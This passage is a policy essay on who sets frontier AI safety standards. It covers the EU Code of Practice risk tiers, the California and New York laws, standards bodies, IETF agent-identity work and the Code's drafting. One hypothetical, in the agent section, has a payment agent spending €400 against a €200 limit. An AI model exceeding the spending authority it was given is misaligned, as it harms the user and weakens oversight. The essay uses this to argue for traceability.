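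### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter requires signatories to define risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for particular safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must also add a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail. The measure does not specify a capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

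Suppose two developers each ask 100 people with no training in biology to plan a laboratory task that a weapon-maker would need to do. In each test, ten people succeed on their own and 24 succeed with help from the developer's model.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | The number who succeed at least doubles | At least 50 people succeed |
| Level at which it acts, after the safety margin | 18 people | 40 people |
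| Result with 24 successes | Tier reached | Tier not reached |
| Next step | Add the safeguards in its framework | Release the model with its usual safeguards |

Developer A also has to define a higher tier that its model has not reached. Apart from that, both developers have followed the procedure, even though they treat the same result differently. The AI Office can ask Developer B to justify its tier, but without an official number for comparison, officials would have to make their own case that 50 is too high.

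Legislators in California and New York defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of dangerous behaviour. But their laws don't give a probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and each developer sets its own capability thresholds.

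Developers must then follow their own frameworks. New York can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If Developer A released its model without the safeguards it promised, the state could penalise it, even though Developer B, having promised less, could lawfully release an equally capable model with the same safeguards as A's. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks discourages this, because researchers and customers can see when one company's thresholds are much laxer than its competitors'.

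New York has more room to tighten these rules. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office, funded by fees on developers, that will enforce the Act and issue rules. The Act mentions extra reporting and publication requirements, so the office could probably demand a fuller explanation of a threshold more easily than impose a different one.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Martino Lena's proposed public taxonomy would make developers disclose decisions such as when they stopped testing. It would make Developers A and B easier to compare, but Developer B could keep its tier.

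#### How practice fills the gaps

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks. Both state legislatures acknowledged this in their findings, which call such frameworks an existing "industry best practice", and the two laws made this kind of document compulsory.

Organisations that don't write official standards also shape these documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a template framework that anyone may copy. According to METR (2025), the template draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on features common to companies' existing policies. A new developer that copied it would adopt some features of its competitors' policies, and its framework would then become further evidence of common practice. METR cautions that the template does not necessarily represent its own idea of a good framework.

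The Commission is also still adding detail to the Code. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The analysis recommends what providers should do first and includes a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but a cautious company will probably follow it because the enforcer published it.

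Enforcement could settle more of these questions. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But its capacity is limited. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the office's safety unit. A year later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36.

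### Candidate authors

Several bodies could write more precise requirements, but each lacks something the task needs.

| Candidate | Who decides | Relevant work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC's AI committee, SC 42 | National delegations | General standards on terminology, robustness and risk; guidance on human oversight out for a vote until February 2026 | Slow, and mostly not about frontier models |
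| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies, with weighted votes | EN 18286 on quality management, cited in October 2026 | The current request covers high-risk systems |
| NIST, the US standards agency, and its AI centre | US government | A voluntary risk management framework; model evaluations | No power to regulate |
| Other national AI safety institutes | Their governments | Model evaluations and research | Mostly no power to regulate |
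| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Technical reports on members' safety practices | Its members would have to follow the rules |
| IETF | Participants, by rough consensus | Drafts and sessions in 2026 on AI agents | Does not cover dangerous capabilities |

SC 42 has the broadest membership, but it has drawbacks for a fast-moving subject. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the committee responds to proposals from its members, typically revises standards every five years and sells most of them. A standard on testing frontier models could be out of date long before its first scheduled revision. The committee can revise it sooner, but only if its members agree.

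The AI Act lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists, so CEN and CENELEC could eventually replace the Code with a standard of their own. Their record on standards for high-risk systems suggests this would take years, and the committee would again include many of the companies that had to comply.

Government safety institutes combine technical staff with public authority. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies that focus on evaluating advanced models and have no regulatory powers. It also cites critics who worry that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and that working closely with companies could affect their impartiality. A new administration can also change an institute's priorities. In 2025, for example,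 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Fort compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. A group of like-minded governments would be quick and expert but have low legitimacy, while a body as inclusive as SC 42 would have high legitimacy but be slow and less expert. An agreement that includes the US and China would fall between them on speed and legitimacy. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Fort suggests that safety thresholds would suit the like-minded group because its members have a similar appetite for risk. That recommendation is awkward because a catastrophe could harm people in countries that had no part in choosing the threshold, so legitimacy matters most here.

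Governments are also discussing a separate international body to monitor AI safety. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway lead the proposal, 20 other countries have signed it, and the EU supports it despite US resistance to international rules. Monitoring could show which safety practices work, but the proposal would not by itself produce a standard.

### The identity and authority of AI agents

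AI agents carry out tasks on people's behalf, for example by using websites and other software. Anyone supervising them needs to know which agent acted, who sent it and what it had permission to do. Engineers at the IETF are working on these questions, which are closer to the organisation's usual work than deciding when a model is too dangerous.

The work grew quickly during 2026. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, a session in March listed related projects at W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards. In May, Reddy, Sarker and Yao (2026) proposed requirements, including agent identity and authentication, in *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements*. Two of them work for Nokia and the third for China Mobile. In July, staff from both companies and Huawei presented the case for new work.

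Telecoms companies were prominent in making the case, but a list of presenters would again leave out some of those with influence. The July slides from the IETF (2026) propose deriving requirements from de facto standards in open-source projects. The developers of those standards could shape the requirements without giving a talk, much as the policy token's supporters gained influence by promising to deploy it.

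In November the IETF held a session called AUDIT to discuss whether and how to start work on tracing what agents do. The agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and draft charter. This is a good time for outsiders to take part because the charter will limit what the group can discuss, as at AIPREF.

Several groups are also proposing ways to give agents authority. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth, an existing standard that lets one application use an account on another without the user's password. A separate IETF group is working on an identity system for agents.

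Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to book a hotel for no more than €200 a night, and the agent passes the payment to a second agent. The hotel needs proof that the second agent may spend that amount, but not the traveller's medical history or reason for travelling. But if the second agent spends €400, an investigator may want to trace every instruction back to the traveller.

A detailed record would help the investigator but could expose the traveller. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. But if every agent carries a lasting identifier, companies might connect one person's job search, shopping and health appointments. C2PA faced a similar choice and removed named people from its core format. The drafters could require a separate identifier for each service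 and restrict access to the full record, but somebody would then have to decide who may see it.

### How the EU drafted its Code

The safety chapter came from a different process than the IETF's or JTC 21's. The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they wrote the text. Companies could comment on it but could not block it with a vote.

| | Code of Practice | JTC 21's harmonised standards |
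|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | 13 independent experts | Experts whom national bodies appoint |
| Who can comment before it is final | About 1,000 participants | Committee members, then others at public enquiry |
| Drafts before the final text | Three published drafts | Working drafts inside the committee, then one for public enquiry |
| Who approves it | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states | National bodies, then the Commission |
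| Legal benefit | A recognised way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity |

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups and academics. Like CEN and CENELEC's claims about JTC 21, this list doesn't show how many people came from each group.

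The experts published their first draft six weeks later (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Participants discussed it in working group meetings during the week of 18 November, where they could speak, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions through interactive polls. If all 1,000 had spoken for one minute each, their comments would have taken almost 17 hours, so most had to rely on polls and written feedback.

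Model providers also had their own workshops, which the European Commission lists alongside the working groups as a source of the views in each draft. Holding separate workshops made some sense, because a code that providers refused to sign would have achieved little. But it also gave the companies that would have to comply an extra chance to persuade the drafters.

#### Changes between drafts, and who was heard

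The chairs described the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a significant advance on the second. They had focused on streamlining its structure, clarifying and simplifying the text, and adding essential details. Streamlining can remove repetition or a duty that somebody found inconvenient, so this description doesn't show who benefited from the changes. Participants had until 30 March 2025 to send written comments. The Commission had expected a finished code by May but published it on 10 July. The process took just over nine months from the opening meeting, still much less time than EN 18286 took.

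The strongest claims that participants were heard come from the organisers. The chairs wrote that the chapter incorporates feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and that it required "difficult trade-offs". *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), also credits input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Neither statement links a particular comment to a change in the text, whereas AIPREF's public record makes it possible to do so in Needham's case.

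The final text contains something for each side. Providers define their own risk tiers, but they must give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Providers normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. Independent researchers had an obvious interest in that limit, but the text does not show whether they asked for it.

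Signatures offer some evidence that providers could accept the result. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Civil society groups had no comparable way to accept or reject the final text.

Companies also have a continuing role in applying the Code. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. The taskforce's rules and membership list are public, so outsiders can at least see which companies belong, which they can't do for JTC 21.

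The drafters wrote the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would face its duties. But under the Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be covered, and the chairs warned that this could include hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years. Independent authorship kept the companies from controlling the wording, but the Commission still has to keep the rules useful.

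### The case for developers writing the standards

Developers know their models best because they can test versions that nobody else has seen and read reasoning that customers can't. At AIPREF's Zürich meeting, a search company's explanation of how its system worked changed the definition of search, and a safety standard will need similar information. But developers also bear much of the cost of a strict standard, through extra tests, delayed releases and lost sales. This gives them a reason to call an expensive safeguard impractical, and outsiders may be unable to check whether it is.

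Industry can fairly reply that drafters need to know about costs. Officials who had never run an evaluation might demand one that took a year and detected very little. This is a good reason to consult developers at every stage, but not to give them the final decision. The Code's rule on outside evaluators gives others a way to gain some of the same knowledge, although each provider still publishes its own criteria for choosing the evaluators.

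The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls developers "best positioned to define systemic risk" but says organisations using their models often see sooner how harm occurs. A hospital, for example, may notice a dangerous failure that never appeared in the developer's tests. A standards committee made up mostly of developers would lack that experience.

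#### Agreement and ambition

Companies are more likely to use standards they have agreed to, as the failure of Do Not Track suggests. But a group seeking general agreement may choose requirements that every member already meets.

Suppose five developers run 10, 8, 8, 5 and 2 of the same ten safety tests. If each will accept only what it already does, the standard will require two tests and change nothing. A standard requiring five tests would improve only the weakest developer's practice, which most needs to improve. California's legislators made a similar point when they found that some companies' reporting was insufficient. A modest minimum can therefore be worth having, especially if it is raised later.

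A higher minimum standard still needs the weakest developer's agreement unless a law makes it compulsory. New York's Act will apply to large developers whether or not they agree with it, so legislators there have less reason to settle for what every company already does. But bills can also lose requirements before they pass. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The final law instead requires developers to describe how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Moving a decision from a committee to a legislature therefore doesn't guarantee a stricter rule, though comparing the two versions doesn't show who got the audits removed.

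#### Authority over other people's safety

Even a well-informed committee may lack the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Testing can estimate how much a model helps a would-be weapon-maker, but not whether the model's benefits justify that risk. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) call the reliance on industry for such choices a "democratic deficit". The criticism is more persuasive because Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that gain influence from the present arrangement.

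A strong defense of private standards is that committees of engineers have long decided how much danger is acceptable in buildings and machines. Legislatures knowingly leave this work to them because lawmakers can't write detailed tests or update them quickly. Hadfield and Clark also accept that this is a problem, and call it a "technical deficit". Elected lawmakers can still replace a standard they dislike.

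That answer works best when officials can see the consequences of a bad standard and correct it. Building failures are common enough for engineers to learn from, but a frontier model might cause a catastrophe without smaller failures first. The people harmed may never have used the model. It therefore makes sense for legislators to set the largest acceptable probability of a defined harm, and for technical experts to decide which tests and safeguards would keep a model below that limit. California and New York have defined the harm but have not set an acceptable probability. Such small probabilities would be hard to estimate, and a precise legal limit could make weak estimates seem more credible than they are.

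Hadfield and Clark propose a different division of work. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Competition would encourage the regulators to develop better technical methods. Companies might prefer the most lenient regulator, so governments would audit the regulators' results and could refuse them a licence.

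Audits of results would work better for some harms than for others. A government could judge a regulator of bank software by counting how many fraudulent payments got through. For catastrophes, a good record would be very weak evidence of good supervision. If a regulator's poor supervision left a 1% chance of disaster each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. The government would have to examine the regulator's tests and thresholds directly, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the proposal is meant to draw from the private sector.
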